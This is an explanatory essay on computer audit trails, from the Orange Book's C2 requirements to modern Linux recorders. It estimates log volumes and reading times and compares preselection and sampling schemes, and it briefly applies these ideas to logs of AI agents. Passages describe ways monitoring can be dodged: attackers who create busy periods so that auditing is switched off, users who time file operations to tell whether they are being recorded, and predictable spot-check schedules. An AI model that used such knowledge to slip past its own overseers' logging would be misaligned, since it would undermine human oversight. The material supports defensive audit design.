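# Audit volume, selective recording and unread audit trails, from C2 operating systems to AI agents

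## What a C2 audit trail records and who was meant to read it

An audit trail is the sequence of records a computer system stores about security-relevant events, such as who logged in, which files they opened and what an administrator changed. Organisations keep audit trails so that they can trace an action to the person who took it, but a busy system can write far more records than anyone has time to read. Operators of AI agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell or a browser) also keep logs, which raises the same question of who reads them.

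Much of the vocabulary of the subject comes from the US military. In August 1983 the Defense Department's Computer Security Center, renamed the National Computer Security Center in 1985, published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), nicknamed the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) adopted the text, with a few changes, as a standard. The TCSEC is a rating scheme for products. A vendor submitted an operating system, evaluators examined and tested it, and the Center placed it in one of seven classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class above D includes the requirements of the classes below it.

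Class C2, "controlled access protection", is the lowest class that requires an audit trail. A C1 system is suited to cooperating users and need not hold individuals accountable, but a C2 system must identify each user uniquely and attach that identity to every auditable action the user takes. C2 mattered for far more than the few products that reached higher ratings. Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection* recounts that a national policy of July 1987 gave federal agencies five years to provide this level of protection on any system whose users had differing authorisations, and that a Defense Department directive set its own deadline of 1992.

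The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a system's security policy. In a high-class system it may be a small kernel that evaluators can analyse closely. When a vendor adds security to an existing operating system, the TCB includes much of that system, and such products stay in the lower classes. The TCB writes the audit trail, and must also protect it from tampering and let only authorised people read it. This protection is fairly weak at C2. An intruder who takes over the TCB can alter the trail, so Brown (1987), in *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems*, a report that the Aerospace Corporation prepared for the Center, recommended offline storage or hardware protection for trails at C2 and B1.

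### The events and the fields

The audit clause for C2 fills one paragraph. The TCB "shall be able to record" these kinds of event:

- use of the identification and authentication mechanisms, which mostly means logins
- introduction of an object into a user's address space (the memory a user's programs work in), for instance by opening a file or starting a program
- deletion of objects
- actions of computer operators, system administrators and security officers
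- other security-relevant events

The last item is open-ended, and guidance on the clause differs about what it covers. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) lists printed output among the events that "shall" be auditable at C2, although the 1985 clause does not mention printing and the Center had reserved "shall" for what the TCSEC itself requires. Similarly, Brown put closing a file among the events for class B2, while Baker counted it at C2, as a deletion from the user's address space. On Baker's reading, a fully audited system writes a second record whenever a program closes a file, which makes the trail noticeably larger.

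Every C2 audit record must include the date and time, the user, the type of event, and whether the event succeeded. Login records must also include the origin of the request, such as a terminal, and records of opened or deleted objects must include the object's name. A reviewer can therefore learn that a certain user opened a certain file at a certain minute, but not what the user read in it or why.

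A record from Sun's Solaris operating system shows what this looks like in practice. Its audit subsystem goes back to an add-on whose features Sun Microsystems' *SunSHIELD Basic Security Module Guide* (2000) describes as those "defined as C2" in the TCSEC. To produce a sample trail, Winiger (2013), in *Oracle Solaris Audit Quick Start*, connected from a machine called lethe to one called holger under the user name gww, and then mistyped a password while switching to an administrative role, audconf. The system wrote an 80-byte record of the failed switch:

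| Field | Content of the record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 2011-11-17 15:21:07.564 | local time on holger |
| User | gww | the name used at login |
| Type of event | su | an attempt to take on another identity |
| Success or failure | failure | the password was wrong |
| Origin | lethe | the machine at the user's end |
| Extra text | audconf | the role the user wanted |

The record contains the name root because the program was running with the powers of that account, which has full control of the system, during the attempt. It also contains gww because, according to Sun Microsystems, the system assigns an audit ID at login and every process in the session inherits it, even after the user changes identity. Without this ID, the trail would lead back to an account that several people might share.

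The trail records a second failure thirteen seconds later and a successful switch to audconf nineteen seconds after that. The cause here was a mistyped password, but an intruder who guessed the password on the third try would have left the same three records. Someone has to look at them, and perhaps call gww, to tell which happened.

### Logging and auditing

*A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) distinguishes logging, which is making a record, from auditing, which is analysing it. Auditing has three steps: reduce the log by removing what is irrelevant, analyse what remains, and notify a person or a program of the result. In Bishop's example, a guard logs people as they enter and leave a building. At the end of the day a clerk crosses out everyone who has both arrived and left (reduction), checks whether the people still inside have permission to be there at night (analysis), and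 calls the security office about anyone who does not (notification). If the clerk doesn't do this, the sign-in sheet is still accurate, but the security office doesn't find out who is there without permission.

Bishop also worked out what a log must contain for a reader to reconstruct what happened. The relevant part of the system, such as everyone's rights over one file, passes through a sequence of states σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and a log is complete if the reader can recover the whole sequence from it. Bishop proved that a log is complete if and only if it meets three conditions. Each entry must point back to a single command, entity and value. The first entry must record the starting state σ₀. Every later transition must have an entry giving either the new state or the action that caused it. The result assumes that the chosen part of the system includes everything that can affect it. A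 log of permission-changing system calls does not meet this assumption if a user can also change permissions by writing directly to the disk.

A C2 trail is a log of actions. The audit clause does not require a snapshot of the starting state, and Bishop observed that most mechanisms of this type either skip the snapshot or assume that the system was secure to begin with. The National Computer Security Center wanted the trail to be sufficient to reconstruct a complete sequence of security-relevant events. If an administrator has switched off recording for some of those events, a reader can no longer reconstruct the full sequence and can only use the trail to investigate the events that were recorded.

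The defence documents use "audit" for both recording events and reading the records, which causes confusion. The Center used the word to cover recording, examining and reviewing. Brown used it mainly for something the TCB does, which is to examine each event and check whether to record it. The C2 clause ends by requiring that the administrator "be able to selectively audit" the actions of chosen users, which could mean recording only those users or reading only their records. Brown took "audit" in that clause to mean something a person does. The Center accepted either interpretation, so a vendor could offer selection before the event (preselection) or by query afterwards.

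### Being able to record, recording, and reviewing

"Audit" can mean a system's ability to record an event, an administrator's choice to record it, or someone's later review of the record. C2 requires the ability to record.

Brown writes that the TCSEC requirements include "only the ability to record such data", and that the system will not record a class of events unless the administrator enables it. The National Computer Security Center did not recommend that administrators switch off all recording, but it allowed vendors to provide that option, reasoning that the purpose was to supply a capability and not to impose the TCSEC on people who did not want it. Solaris 11, for example, records logins, logouts, role and password changes, and screen locks by default, according to Winiger, and can record much more if an administrator enables it.

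The operative clause is the better guide to what C2 required, although other passages suggest that logging itself was mandatory. The TCSEC's introduction states that audit information "must be selectively kept" so that actions can be traced to the responsible party, and Brown's own report remarks at one point that certain actions must always be logged. However, a rating applied to a product, which evaluators usually judged before the customer had installed it. They could test whether the product was able to write a record, but not how an administrator would later configure it. The Department of Defense was explicit that a product's rating did not amount to approval of any particular installation. A designated official at the site was responsible for that approval and for the site's security.

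C2 does not require anyone to review the audit trail. The TCSEC's general objective for accountability is only that a competent person be able to evaluate the information in reasonable time and without undue difficulty. The closest C2 requirement is that the vendor's manual for administrators give the procedures for examining the audit files. C2 also does not require the system to raise an alarm. That requirement starts at class B3, where the system itself must watch for an accumulation of suspicious events and notify the security administrator immediately. Below B3, detection depends on someone examining the trail.

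Other rules covered how often reviewers should read the trail. The Center's guide says that the trail "should be reviewed at least once a week", and its preface explains that "should" marks a recommendation that is not in the TCSEC. The guide adds that a week might well be too long and that sites should adjust the interval to the amount of data they expect. Brown reported weekly review as a requirement of government policy, citing the Defense Department's *Industrial Security Manual*. That manual did say that the security supervisor or a designee "shall review the audit trail logs at least weekly", to check that the system was recording properly and that someone had dealt with any anomaly. Both accounts are right, because the manual applied to contractors who handled classified information. The department's manual for its own computer systems called for a log that would permit "a regular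 security review" and, in the passage the TCSEC quotes, set no interval. An extract from the intelligence directive DCID 6/3, headed *Protection Level 2*, also specifies weekly review, along with five years' retention.

A contractor running a C2 system in 1987 had to read the audit trail every week, but the C2 rating did not impose that duty. Another customer could buy the same operating system and never record or read an audit trail, and it would still be rated C2.

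The National Computer Security Center described an auditor who chooses the events to record, sets the flags that turn on recording, and analyses the trail. At the lower classes it allowed the system administrator to fill that role, and Baker confirms that a single privileged role is acceptable at C2. The Center recommended separating the two jobs, quoting the computer scientist Virgil Gligor's warning that combining them puts the entire security function in the hands of "a single, unaccountable individual". C2 did not require this separation, so on a small site the one person entitled to read the trail could easily be the person with the most power to misuse the system.

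### What the trail was for

The Center's guide, drawing on Gligor, gives five goals for an audit mechanism:

1. to allow review of patterns of access, by object, by process and by individual, and of how well the protection mechanisms work
2. to allow discovery of repeated attempts, by users or outsiders, to bypass protection
3. to allow discovery of any use of privileges greater than the user's own, as when a programmer takes on an administrator's role
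4. to deter people from habitually trying to bypass protection
5. to give users additional assurance that the system records such attempts and that someone discovers them

If nobody reads the trail, the first three of these purposes are not met, at least until an investigator turns to the records after an incident that came to light some other way. The fifth can still be partly met. The Center pointed out that the trail helps in assessing the damage even after a successful attack, and a trail nobody read beforehand can do that if it recorded the right events.

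For auditing to deter misuse, the Center said, the would-be perpetrator must know that the audit mechanism exists and must also know of "its active use" to detect attempts. It therefore counted ordinary users as users of the audit mechanism, because they have to understand what it means for them. Baker's restatement of the goal requires only that users know their actions "are being audited", which could be true even if nobody opens the records. People are deterred by the belief that someone is looking, so an unread trail might deter them until they found out. System administrators and their colleagues would be the first to find out, and their misuse does the most harm.

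Brown called the audit trail the major defence against unauthorised disclosure at C2, since that class lacks the stronger design requirements of the classes above it. Brown's main concern was that the volume of recorded material might make a violation impossible to find. A site that recorded everything could then miss an illegal disclosure even though the trail contained a record of it.

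## Estimating how much a full trail produces and how long it takes to read

Brown worried that a violation could be recorded in the trail and never found. Whether that happens depends on how many records a site's machines write in a day and how many of them a person can read. A site can estimate both in advance, but administrators have often learned how much their machines write only when the disk filled up.

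### One command, many records

Brown expected successful accesses to objects to generate most of the audit messages on any system, and thought it more important to control that class than any other. Most other events on the C2 list happen when a person does something, such as a user logging in once or twice a day or an administrator occasionally changing a permission. Programs generate successful accesses all day by opening files, most of which the user has never heard of.

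One of the simplest Unix commands is echo, which prints back whatever the user types after it. When a script runs it as a separate program on a typical Linux machine, the shell (the program that interprets commands) first makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces itself with the program file /bin/echo. A loader then opens an index of the installed libraries, looks up the standard C library, opens it, maps several pieces of it into memory and closes both files. Often the program also opens a file of language settings. Finally, it writes the text to the screen and exits.

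The C2 clause covers the start of the program and each file it opens, so this one command yields three or four records. Counting closed files too, as Baker did, nearly doubles that. Modern recorders usually write a record for each system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) ran /bin/echo 50,000 times under eAudit, a recorder that covers 81 kinds of system call. eAudit wrote 4.1 million records, about 82 per command, and lost none. Some of these come from the shell, and eAudit writes two records for certain calls, one at the start and one at the end.

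A badly chosen event type makes this much worse. Karen Wieprecht told the linux-audit mailing list about accidentally selecting a "write" event on IRIX, Silicon Graphics's Unix system. Every character typed at the terminal counted as a write and produced its own record, and the machine crashed.

### The two formulas

The volume of a trail is a product of three quantities:

V = r × b × t

Here r is the number of recorded events per second, b is the average size of a record in bytes, and t is the time in seconds. The time it takes to read the trail is

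T = r × t × s

where s is the number of seconds a reader spends on each record. The record size b appears only in the first formula. A more compact format saves disk space, but the reader still has just as many records to get through.

In June 2005, while the developers of Linux's audit system were working out how much disk space it would need, Steve Grubb of Red Hat asked on their mailing list how much audit data other systems produced. Schaufler (2005), in *audit.log space requirements*, replied that a largish, busy IRIX server wrote about 20 MB a minute when it recorded file opens and attribute changes but not packet deliveries. At that rate around the clock, it would write 28.8 GB a day.

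To convert bytes to records we need b. Schaufler roughly guessed 200 bytes per event for IRIX. Michael Thompson of IBM had already measured Linux, where a run of its system-call tests logged 2,133 lines in 302,539 bytes, about 141 bytes a line. A standard system call produced three linked records totaling 483 bytes. The table applies these sizes, and a middle value, to the IRIX server's 28.8 GB, assuming one second of reading per record and an eight-hour working day.

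| Bytes per record | Where the size comes from | Records per day | Working days to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Schaufler's guess for IRIX | 144 million | 5,000 |
| 300 | a middle value | 96 million | about 3,300 |
| 483 | Thompson's measurement on Linux | 60 million | about 2,070 |

I would not put much weight on any single row. The first is a guess about the right system, and the last is a measurement from a test suite on a different system. The conclusion is the same whichever row is used. At 200 bytes per record, the server writes 1,667 records a second, and a site would need 5,000 people reading eight hours a day, every day, to keep up with that one server. If the server is busy for only eight hours a day, the site would still need about 1,700.

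One second per record also understates the site's reviewing work. A reviewer can notice a user name and a file name in that time, but cannot decide whether the access was legitimate. For the mistyped password on holger, that decision might have taken a phone call.

Even a heavily reduced trail takes a long time to read. Schaufler said that an administrator who cared only about logins and failed attempts to use privilege could cut the IRIX trail to about 4 MB a day. That setting leaves out every successful file access, but at 200 bytes a record it still produces 20,000 records a day, or five and a half hours of reading. (Login records contain few pathnames, so they are probably shorter than 200 bytes, which would mean more records.) A reviewer who followed the National Computer Security Center's advice and read the trail once a week would need about 39 hours each time, a full working week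 for one server.

### What makes a record large

Schaufler said pathnames were the main cause of large records. Renaming a file on IRIX could store three pairs of pathnames and push one record past 2,000 bytes. Grubb worried that Linux wrote its records as text, while other systems used a binary format. Schaufler replied that this shouldn't matter in the long run, because pathnames would take up more space than everything else on most production systems.

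That may hold for a trail of file opens, but not for one that includes reads and writes, which refer to a file by a short number that the program received on opening it. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) compared record sizes on postmark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server's handling of files. The average was 850 bytes for auditd, the standard Linux audit daemon, 175 for a monitoring tool called sysdig, and 17 for their own eAudit, although all three kept the same information about each call. eAudit's records are smaller because it uses a single byte for the type of event, a shortened timestamp, and variable-length numbers. So b can differ fiftyfold between tools on the same workload, even though the number of records to read is the same. A site that uses someone else's gigabytes per day without checking which tool wrote them can be wrong by that much.

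### Volumes on working machines

In a 2010 forum thread, *sizing of the audit trails in HP-UX/11i v3 properly*, an administrator preparing a bank's systems for the payment-card industry's security standard reported that Hewlett-Packard's Unix produced 20 megabytes of audit data a minute, the same rate as IRIX, with the default events switched on for all users.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses*, collected system events from Linux and Windows computers in an enterprise. An average desktop produced more than a million events a day, and a server produced 10 to 100 times as many. A group of 100 computers produced over 200 million events a day, which filled databases of more than 200 GB. Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, ran ten server and ten client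 virtual machines for 30 days, with auditd recording 60 kinds of system call. The smallest log reached 60 GB and the largest just over 1,100 GB. They also give an average of 130 GB a day for servers, but I use the range because that average is inconsistent with a maximum of 1,100 GB in a month. Inam, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *FAuST*, found reports of 1 GB to 33 GB per machine per day.

| Machines | What the trail covered | Volume per machine per day |
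|---|---|---|
| Busy IRIX server (Schaufler) | file opens and attribute changes | 28.8 GB |
| The same, turned down (Schaufler) | logins and failed use of privilege | 4 MB |
| HP-UX server at a bank | default events, all users | 28.8 GB |
| 100 Linux and Windows computers (Xu and colleagues) | low-level system events | 2 GB, stored in a database |
| Ten client machines (Ma and colleagues) | 60 system calls | 5 GB |
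| Busiest of 20 machines (Ma and colleagues) | 60 system calls | 37 GB |

The figures for the two Unix servers are near the top of the modern range, although today's machines are far faster. This is probably because they were extrapolated from a busy minute to a whole day, whereas the later studies include nights and idle desktops. Even with idle time included, a million records from one desktop would take 35 working days to read, and a day's output from the 100 computers would take nearly 7,000.

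Stress tests give much higher figures. In a three-minute run of the postmark benchmark, sysdig wrote 9 GB, auditd 26 GB and a research system called CamFlow 41 GB. Sekar and colleagues took the sysdig figure, assumed that an ordinary host averages a tenth of that rate, and estimated more than 400 GB a day. That is over ten times what the busiest machine in the other studies produced, so the assumed rate looks too high for most hosts.

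A site therefore does best to measure its own machines, as the HP-UX administrator did, and to include the busy hours in the sample. For a quick test under load, Schaufler recommended compiling the Unix kernel, which opens many files, or running a command that lists every file on the disk, and then three copies of that command at once. Later evidence also supports compiling as a test, since *High-throughput Ingest of Provenance Records into Accumulo* (2016) puts the trail from one such task at 2 to 4 GB. Schaufler also suggested turning on records of packet delivery, which some earlier evaluations had required, and then starting the graphical desktop.

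### What recording costs the machine

A trail takes processor time as well as disk space. Brown warned that enabling all events could slow a processor significantly, and that just checking whether each event should be recorded might take up a lot of its time. Separate settings for each user added to the overhead, because the system had to hold them all in memory or look them up on disk. A system could skip the check and record everything, as Control Data's NOS operating system did, and leave the sorting to a reduction tool.

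Ma and colleagues broke down auditd's overhead on Linux and found that the kernel's filters, which check whether to record an event, took fairly little time. Most of the time went on passing records out of the kernel and writing them to disk. This suggests that recording everything to avoid the check would make the machine slower.

Published slowdowns range from a few per cent to eightfold, and they are hard to compare without the workload and the share of records that went missing:

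| Recorder | Workload and settings | Cost | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris 8 C2 auditing | none stated | about 10% | not stated |
| auditd (Ma and colleagues) | server and client programs, 60 system calls | over 40% | not stated |
| auditd (Sekar and colleagues) | two-core machine, 80 system calls: repeated runs of echo; postmark | 5 times slower; 8 times slower | none |
| SPADE, which builds on auditd (Houssel and colleagues) | 50,000 runs of echo, default settings | 13.4% more processor time | over 90% |
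| CamFlow (Houssel and colleagues) | 50,000 web connections; 50,000 file writes | 55%; 45% | about 95% |
| eAudit (Houssel and colleagues) | the same two | 5.9%; 12% | none |

The Solaris figure is a rule of thumb from *Using Basic Security Module (BSM), Tripwire, System Logs, and Symantec's ITA*, a paper written for a security certification.

SPADE and CamFlow are provenance systems, which turn the records into a graph of which process affected which file. Their percentages understate the slowdown from full recording, because a recorder that drops nine records in ten skips most of the work. auditd loses nothing in the same test because it slows the workload down until it can keep up. Sekar and colleagues had to slow the same benchmarks about threefold before sysdig stopped losing records, and eight- to sixteenfold before CamFlow did. It is less clear why SPADE lost so much when auditd alone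 lost nothing. The records may have gone missing after auditd passed them on, while SPADE was building its graph.

eAudit suggests that much of the cost was a matter of engineering. It collects records in small batches on each processor core before handing them over, and across seven benchmarks on up to twelve cores it lost nothing and lengthened running times by about 18% on average. That average includes tests designed to make system calls as fast as the hardware allows. Without those the figure was 5.8%. Protecting the trail costs a little more. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, added a mechanism that reveals any later alteration of a record, and reported a total overhead of 15%.

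### Sizing for the worst case

The average audit rate determines how fast the disk fills, and the peak rate determines how fast the storage device must write. Brown told designers to base the peak on heavy use with every audit record enabled. Brown also noticed that the extra checks slow file access, so the trail may grow fastest when the machine is running below its normal top speed. An estimate based on an unaudited machine will therefore be somewhat high, which is safer when buying equipment.

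Peak volume can be far above the average. The most intense of Sekar and colleagues' tests made about 17 million system calls a second on a twelve-core desktop. Recording them all would mean writing more than 14 GB a second at auditd's 850 bytes a record, but roughly 290 MB a second at eAudit's 17 bytes, which an ordinary solid-state disk can manage.

Brown suggested that in the rare moments when records arrive faster than the device can write them, the system could hold up all other work until the trail caught up, send a warning to the printing console, or shut itself down. Brown preferred that it note the missing records in the trail, provided records were lost about as rarely as the medium itself developed a serious fault. SPADE and CamFlow, which lost over 90% of their records in the tests above, fall far short of that standard.

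Capacity depended partly on how often an operator would be willing to change the tape. Brown thought that an operator who had to change it too often would be tempted to ignore it. A small stand-alone minicomputer might need its audit medium archived once a day, and a larger machine with a full-time operator as often as once an hour. A standard 2,400-foot reel of the period held at most 180 MB at its highest common density, so an hourly change corresponds to no more than 3 MB a minute. Schaufler's IRIX server would have filled the reel in nine minutes.

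Sites rarely planned like this. Schaufler told Grubb that people usually set aside no space for auditing and then got upset when the system disk filled up. Those who kept auditing after that set aside enough space for about two days of records. He said that sites either threw the records away daily or kept them forever on external media, and few did anything in between. Keeping the IRIX server's trail for the five years specified by the intelligence directive DCID 6/3 would take about 53 TB. Inam and colleagues describe similar habits in recent years: many large organisations won't pay for long-term storage, and products often overwrite their logs after a few months or even days. Xu and colleagues cite an average of 188 days in 2014 before anyone discovered a sophisticated intrusion, so in many cases the records of the break-in would be gone before an investigator knew to look for them.

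Brown described three things the machine can do if the medium fills before someone replaces it. It can stop, store the records temporarily in a protected file on the main disk, or notify its users that the medium is full and continue without recording. Brown called the last option particularly dangerous because an intruder would also learn that nothing was being recorded, but still wanted administrators to have it for times when no sensitive files were available.

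An administrator quoted by Moore in *Linux audit performance impact* complained that the IRIX audit system filled the disk quickly and halted the machine when space ran out. The administrator said that no setting could change this, and so had to switch auditing off during periods of high activity. Sekar and colleagues point out that attackers can wait for a busy period, or create one by flooding the machine with work that looks harmless.

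## Choosing in advance what to record

Most audit systems offer an option between keeping a full trail and switching auditing off, as the IRIX administrator did whenever the machine was busy. With preselection, an administrator decides beforehand which events the system will write to the trail. This reduces processor load and disk use, whereas selecting events by query afterwards (post-selection) does not.

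### From an event to a record

Brown has the TCB first decide whether to let a program open a file, which any C1 system must do anyway, and then check whether the administrator has selected events of that kind. If so, the TCB writes a record. Brown suggested that programmers put a special system call directly after each auditable action, leaving it out where they saw no security interest, for instance when a housekeeping program inside the TCB opens a protected file. The administrator therefore chooses from a list that the system's designers have already shortened.

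The special call looks the event up in a table that the TCB keeps in protected memory. Brown gave each type of event one bit for success and one for failure, or a single number that combines them:

| Value | Success bit | Failure bit | What reaches the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | nothing |
| 1 | on | off | successful attempts |
| 2 | off | on | failed attempts |
| 3 | on | on | all attempts |

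Suppose the value for opening files is 2. A clerk opens the payroll file and the TCB allows it, but the system writes nothing because the success bit is off. When a second clerk tries to open it without permission, the TCB refuses and the system writes a record.

A C2 system must let the administrator audit individual users selectively, so each user needs a separate table of audit settings. To save memory, Brown proposed loading a user's table when that user logs in. The system would load it as soon as someone typed a valid user name, before checking the password, so that the account's settings would also apply if the login failed.

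Solaris works in much the same way. According to Oracle's documentation, it groups events into classes with short names, such as lo for logins, ad for administrative actions, fr for reading files and fc for creating them. A plus sign selects successes only, a minus sign selects failures only, and a caret cancels part of an earlier setting. The documentation gives this sample line for a whole machine:

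`flags:lo,ad,-all,^-fc`

With this setting the system records all logins and administrative actions, and also every failure of any other kind except a failed attempt to create a file. A second file lists exceptions for individual users, with one field for classes the system should always record and another for classes it should never record. At login the system combines them into a mask for that user's processes:

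mask = (machine-wide flags + always flags) − never flags

The never field is subtracted last, so an administrator who leaves "all" in it turns off all recording for that user. The user's trail then looks the same as that of someone who did nothing. Oracle calls this a common mistake.

Changes to the machine-wide file also do not affect processes that are already running. If an administrator becomes suspicious at noon, edits the file and tells the audit daemon to reread it, a session that began at nine keeps its old mask until the administrator changes it with a separate command.

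On Linux, the kernel compares each system call with a list of rules. Guides to securing Linux machines commonly recommend rules like this one:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S open,openat -F exit=-EACCES -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k access`

This rule makes the kernel write a record when a 64-bit program's call to open a file ends in a permission error (EACCES) and the audit ID belongs to an ordinary account, numbered 1000 or above on most distributions. As on Solaris, the audit ID stays the same when the user switches to root. The last part of the rule labels the record "access" so that a reviewer can search for it. The rule doesn't cover 32-bit programs, so the guides pair it with a second one. The kernel applies the first rule that matches, so an exception has to come before the general rule it modifies.

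### Four ways to select

Brown lists four criteria, which a site can use alone or together: the type of event, the user, the object, and some property of the object.

The most common method is to select events by type. Choosing events one by one is tedious, so systems group them into classes, but a class often mixes important events with trivial ones. Pomeranz's *Solaris Basic Security Mode (BSM) Auditing* describes how the Solaris class for changes to file attributes covers changes of owner and permissions, but also every file lock and timestamp update. The class for process events covers program starts, but also each change of directory and each copy that a mail server makes of itself. Pomeranz helped the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended configurations, define a custom class without most of this noise.

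Leaving out one class of events may reduce audit volume less than an administrator hopes. Oracle estimates in its documentation that recording everything a user does except successful file reads still produces about three-quarters of the full volume. A site has to leave out much more than successful reads to get a readable trail from a busy machine.

Selection by user lets a site watch a few people closely and record only suspicious events for everyone else. It misses misuse by people the administrator trusts and by intruders who have stolen their passwords. It may also miss misuse by the administrator, so the National Computer Security Center advised that security administrators should not be able to exclude themselves from recording. The Center also noted that an administrator could stop recording, corrupt some files and restart it, and suggested giving one person the power to switch recording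 off and another the power to switch it back on.

With selection by object, the system records every access to particular files by any user. The Center's example was a nuclear reactor file, and Brown suggested recording access to the audit trail itself, the list of user accounts and any important database. Brown also wanted administrators to be able to exempt objects such as common program libraries, and to apply a setting to a whole directory so that it covered new files as well. But if someone copies the reactor file into a private directory, the system records the access to the original and no later accesses to the copy, unless another rule covers them.

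The fourth method relies mainly on security levels. An administrator can record every access to objects at or above a given level, such as Secret. C2 systems do not have to label objects this way, so the TCSEC requires this method only from class B1 upwards. The method depends on correct labels, and it misses items that are harmless individually but sensitive together. Brown noticed this problem in the audit trail itself, where single records reveal little but an intruder could learn a great deal by reading all of them carefully.

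### Recording only failures

Many sites record only failed attempts, since these look more suspicious than successful ones and should be fewer. This catches an outsider who guesses passwords and a user who attempts unauthorized access. It misses an insider who misuses legitimate access, as the FBI agent Robert Hanssen did while spying for Moscow, because the system allows everything the insider does. It also misses an intruder who has logged in with a stolen password, at least until the intruder tries something the password's owner isn't allowed to do.

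Some intrusion detection programs need the records that this setting discards. Price (1997), in *Host-Based Misuse Detection and Conventional Operating Systems' Audit Data Collection*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, describes one called STAT, which represents an intrusion as a series of changes that take a system from a safe state to a compromised one. A failed action doesn't change the system's state, so STAT's designers kept only the records of successful actions.

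Failures can also be very numerous. When a Solaris program starts, it looks for its libraries in one directory after another, and Pomeranz points out that every directory without the right file counts as a failed read. Solaris could not separate "file not found" from "permission denied". The Linux rule above separates them by recording only the permission error, so it misses an intruder who guesses the names of files that don't exist.

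### Spot checks

Brown proposed monitoring trusted people by recording all of their activity, but only occasionally and without warning. A site would divide its users into ten groups and watch each group on one random day in every two weeks. Businesses audited their paper records in a similar way. The trail shrinks to about a tenth of its full size and still contains successful accesses by people nobody suspects.

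Two weeks contain ten working days, so a single act has a 10% chance of falling on a watched day. If someone commits n acts, each in a different fortnight, the chance that the system records at least one of them is

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Acts, in separate fortnights | Chance that at least one is recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 14 | 77% |
| 22 | 90% |

A person who takes one file every fortnight is more likely than not to appear in the trail after 14 weeks. A person who takes one every working day is certain to appear within the first fortnight. But a person who takes everything in a single afternoon has a 90% chance of leaving no record. The same formula holds for a random tenth of anything, including the logs of AI agents.

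These are the chances that at least one act is recorded, but a reviewer still has to recognise it. If a reviewer recognises a recorded act half the time, the chance of catching someone after seven acts falls from 52% to 30%.

Because the schedule gives each group one watched day per fortnight, a user who knows that Monday was that day also knows that the next nine working days will be unwatched. Brown wanted ordinary users to have no way of telling whether the system was recording them, but conceded that they might be able to tell from how long an operation took. Full recording slows file access, so a user could test for it by timing a few thousand openings of the same file. A site could instead decide at random each morning whether to watch each group, with a one-in-ten chance. Knowing that a group was watched on Monday would then not help a user predict whether it would be watched on Tuesday,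 and the formula would apply to acts on any separate days.

The disk also needs room for several groups' records on the same day, because if each group's day is drawn independently, the ten groups fall on ten different days only about once in 2,800 fortnights. If the draw includes only working days, nobody is watched at a weekend.

### Recording little besides commands

Another approach is to watch everyone all the time but record only one kind of event. In *An Approach to UNIX Security Logging* (1998), Axelsson, Lindqvist and colleagues proposed "lightweight logging", which would record each use of exec, the system call that starts a program, along with the arguments the user gave it. They tested it on data from intrusion experiments and concluded that it was more effective than comparable methods and used no more resources.

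Whether an intrusion leaves a trace under such a policy depends on whether it starts a program, and on whether that program looks out of place:

| Intrusion | Trace in a log of commands |
|---|---|
| An ordinary user exploits a flaw to get a command prompt with root's powers | Yes: a shell runs as root under that user's audit ID |
| A user attacks a privileged program with an overlong argument | Yes: the argument itself |
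| A user runs a program that guesses passwords | Yes, unless the user has renamed the program |
| An insider copies a confidential file with the usual copy command | Yes, but it looks like ordinary work |
| A user opens someone's badly protected file in an editor that is already running | No |
| An attacker makes a network service alter files without starting another program | No |

The first two rows describe buffer overflows, in which an attacker takes control of a program by feeding it more data than it has set aside room for. Lindqvist and Porras (2001), in *eXpert-BSM*, distinguish three kinds, depending on whether the oversized input arrives through a command's arguments, its environment settings, or the data it processes. A log that keeps only arguments would show the oversized input of the first kind. For the other two, it could show only what the attacker started afterwards.

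Larson and Jonsson (2005), in *Reducing system call logs with selective auditing*, tested a related idea on four buffer overflow attacks. Recording only a chosen subset of system calls made the logs much smaller without changing the detection rate. Buffer overflows suit this approach because they make the attacked program behave in ways it normally never does. An insider who copies a file to misuse it makes the same system calls as a colleague who copies it for work, so the result does not show that a small subset is enough to detect insiders.

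*Monitoring user commands using BSM audit logs*, by Wee at the University of California, Davis, gives figures for the volume of such a trail on working machines. Wee configured several Solaris hosts to record only logins and successful exec calls, for all users including root. This is the "success only" value that Brown thought unlikely. Wee lists the sizes of three log files whose names include their start and end times, so a daily rate can be calculated. The last column assumes 200 bytes a record and one second to read each record.

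| Host | Period covered | Log size | Volume per day | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erebus | 2.9 days in November 1997 | 2.6 MB | 0.9 MB | 1.2 hours |
| kanab | 1 day in November 1997 | 2.7 MB | 2.6 MB | 3.6 hours |
| tallac | 85 days from August 1997 | 16 MB | 0.2 MB | 16 minutes |

Storage is no longer a problem at these rates, especially since the files compressed to 7–12% of their original size, but reading is still a burden. One person could keep up with erebus and kanab, but it would take more than half of every working day.

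Wee shortened the task with a script that counts each user's commands. Its sample report for kanab covers 87 commands in less than five minutes. One user ran 51 of them and cleared the screen 23 times, apparently starting a second program each time. The report also lists programs that ran as root under Wee's login name, which is how a stolen command prompt would show up. It omits arguments, so it shows that Wee twice ran a text viewer but not what text Wee viewed. Solaris can add arguments and environment settings to the records, as the CIS configuration does, but this makes them larger.

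### What the operating system cannot record

Preselection can choose only among the events a system can record. Price compared the audit trails of five operating systems (HP-UX, OpenVMS, Solaris, Cray's UNICOS and Windows NT) with the data that five detection systems used. None of the operating systems supplied everything the detection systems needed.

One gap was in recording the commands that people typed. Solaris recorded the system calls that followed from a command, and the use of 14 utility programs, but not the command itself. OpenVMS allowed programs to record commands, but many did not. Editors, mail programs and command interpreters generally wrote no records of their own, so a reviewer had to guess from file opens what the user was doing. On Solaris, network services recorded little or nothing apart from remote logins and file transfers.

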